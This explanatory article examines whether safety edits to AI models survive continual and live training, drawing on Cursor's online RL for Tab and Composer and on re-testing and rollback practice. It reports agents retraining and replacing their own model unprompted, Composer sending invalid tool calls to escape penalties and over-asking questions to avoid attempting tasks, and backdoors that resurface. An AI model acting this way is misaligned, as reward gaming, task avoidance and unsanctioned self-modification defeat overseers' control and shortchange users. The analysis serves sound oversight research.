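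Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't test or recall the copies on other people's computers, so whoever runs a copy decides whether to keep the edit. An AI agent may also make that decision. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that AI agents in controlled experiments had retrained and replaced the open model they ran on without being instructed to.

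A model may also be able to edit its own weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights changed some of them directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether such edits can build on one another or how long they would last. Other researchers had not yet reviewed or replicated the work.

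### Cursor's training on user reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with AI models built in, and it has trained at least two of these models on live use. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next change. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion that a user accepts or rejects is a possible training example. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

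0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours suggestions that users will accept more than 25 percent of the time. The resulting version made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. This means users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

Suppose an engineer edited Tab to show suggestions with as little as a 10 percent chance of acceptance. Under this reward, a suggestion with a 10 percent chance would lose 0.15 on average, so live training would push the model back towards the 25 percent threshold, even though nobody had decided to remove the edit. If the engineer also changed the rewards to 0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one, the threshold would fall to 10 percent, and the same training would support the edit.

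Cursor later applied live training to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It calculates from these rewards how to adjust all the model's weights.
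3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and begins again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release almost five versions in a day. Short cycles help because this kind of training works best on data from the version it is adjusting. For Tab, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect its data.

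In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often after live training, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, but they show that training on user reactions can measurably change a deployed model.

Cursor tests each version of Composer before release and keeps its weights frozen while it serves users. This is safer than the arrangement that worries the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in which a coding assistant's weights change during use without a test at each step. Over a week or a month, though, both arrangements could change a model by a similar amount.

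### How Composer learned to avoid bad rewards

Live training also gave Composer habits that Cursor didn't want. Composer reads files and runs commands by sending formatted instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

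Suppose Composer receives a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and has a 20 percent chance of solving a task. A real attempt receives −0.6 on average and a broken call receives 0, so the broken call scores better. Training makes failed attempts less likely, and some of the probability they lose can shift to broken calls, which are not penalized. This process requires no intention, although Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate.

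Composer's other habit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. It learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Cursor wanted such questions when a request was unclear, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of responses with code changes began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

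In both cases, Composer became less inclined to attempt tasks it might fail. This tendency arose because the reward differed from what Cursor wanted, not because anyone had chosen it or included examples of it in a dataset. Cursor corrected it by changing the reward. This fits the prediction that an edit to the source of reward should outlast an edit to the behaviour alone, since training under the old reward would probably have brought the same habits back.

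Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to sustain, because people who need working code will complain when they don't get it. These complaints protect behaviour that users notice and care about. In early 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting a change, which is too soon to reveal a rare or slow harm. User reactions may even work against an edit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines an assistant that learns to give way whenever someone objects to a refusal, because most people who object have a legitimate purpose and are satisfied when it does.

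The account of Composer comes from Cursor, which had an interest in presenting the method as a success. The report is good evidence that live feedback can reshape a model's dispositions, but nobody tracked a deliberate change to them, so it gives no estimate of how long one would last.

### Learning in use at the large laboratories

Cursor was unusual in 2025, when, according to Jain, most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples, and released a named model every few months. Researchers at the largest companies expected to go further. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. The persistent assistants that OpenAI and Meta launched in autumn 2026 are a more modest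 step, since, as Shivam describes them, they provide continuity by retaining context.

Google researchers have proposed Titans, an architecture that lies between memory and full retraining. A small memory module updates its own weights during use when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. An edit to the main model would remain in place, but the module might learn to counteract it, as the spare weight did in the toy network. The operator could test for this by resetting the module.

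### Re-testing after each update

Snowflake, a data company, recommends testing the current model (the "champion") and a newly trained one (the "challenger") on the same data, and replacing the champion if the challenger does significantly better. The loss of an edit can go unnoticed if the data don't cover the edited behaviour. A challenger that has lost the edit might even score higher, for example if refusing fewer requests makes it look more helpful. The operator therefore needs to test the edit separately and set a minimum score that the challenger must reach, however well it does on other tests.

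Tests should also compare each updated model with the version in which the edit was made. Suppose an edited behaviour appears in 90 percent of test cases and each update lowers that rate by half a percentage point. Every update would pass a test that allows a one-point fall from the previous version, but after 40 updates the rate would have fallen to 70 percent. With one update every five hours, this would take just over eight days. With 1,000 test cases, chance typically moves the result by about one point, so a half-point loss would be hard to detect in any single update.

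When an agent's memory changes rather than its weights, tests on a fixed schedule may not catch a change in behaviour as it happens, because a single highly rated mistake can cause one. Testing after unusual events, such as an exceptional refund, would catch it sooner. The tests should run with the stored memory in place, since the same model may pass without it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and logging what it learns in use. It also proposes checking the model's internals after each update to see whether the features that produce a safe behaviour are still there. This could give an early warning, but checking only the edited part isn't enough, because in Glass and colleagues' experiments refusals returned while the edit was almost intact in the weights. If a system trains on live use, its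 operator must also keep test conversations out of the training data, or the model may learn to pass the tests without behaving the same way elsewhere.

### Re-applying an edit or returning to a saved version

When a test shows that an edit has stopped working after later training, the engineer needs to study the updated network and design a new edit for it rather than apply the old one again. If the original weights were W, the edit added E and later training added U, the network now holds W + E + U. Adding E again gives W + 2E + U, which doubles the edit instead of restoring it. If the edit removed a direction from the weights, removing it again does nothing unless training has put part of it back. The network probably now produces the old behaviour in a different way.

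Restoring a saved version is more certain. For a frozen or fine-tuned model, the operator needs only the old weights and the old surrounding program. If the system stores memory, the operator also needs an earlier copy of it, because restoring the weights alone would leave the harmful text in place. Anyone who downloaded a model can download the published weights again if they are still available.

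With live training, the operator may first have to find the last version in which the edit worked. A month of updates at Cursor's fastest rate would produce 144 versions. The operator could find that version in about eight tests by testing the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the loss, and so on. This works only if the behaviour doesn't return after it is lost, but some backdoors in the replication of *Sleeper Agents* disappeared and came back during the same training run.

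Restoring an old version also discards everything useful that the model has learned since. If the operator restarts live training with the same reward and the same kinds of users, the edit will probably wear away again.
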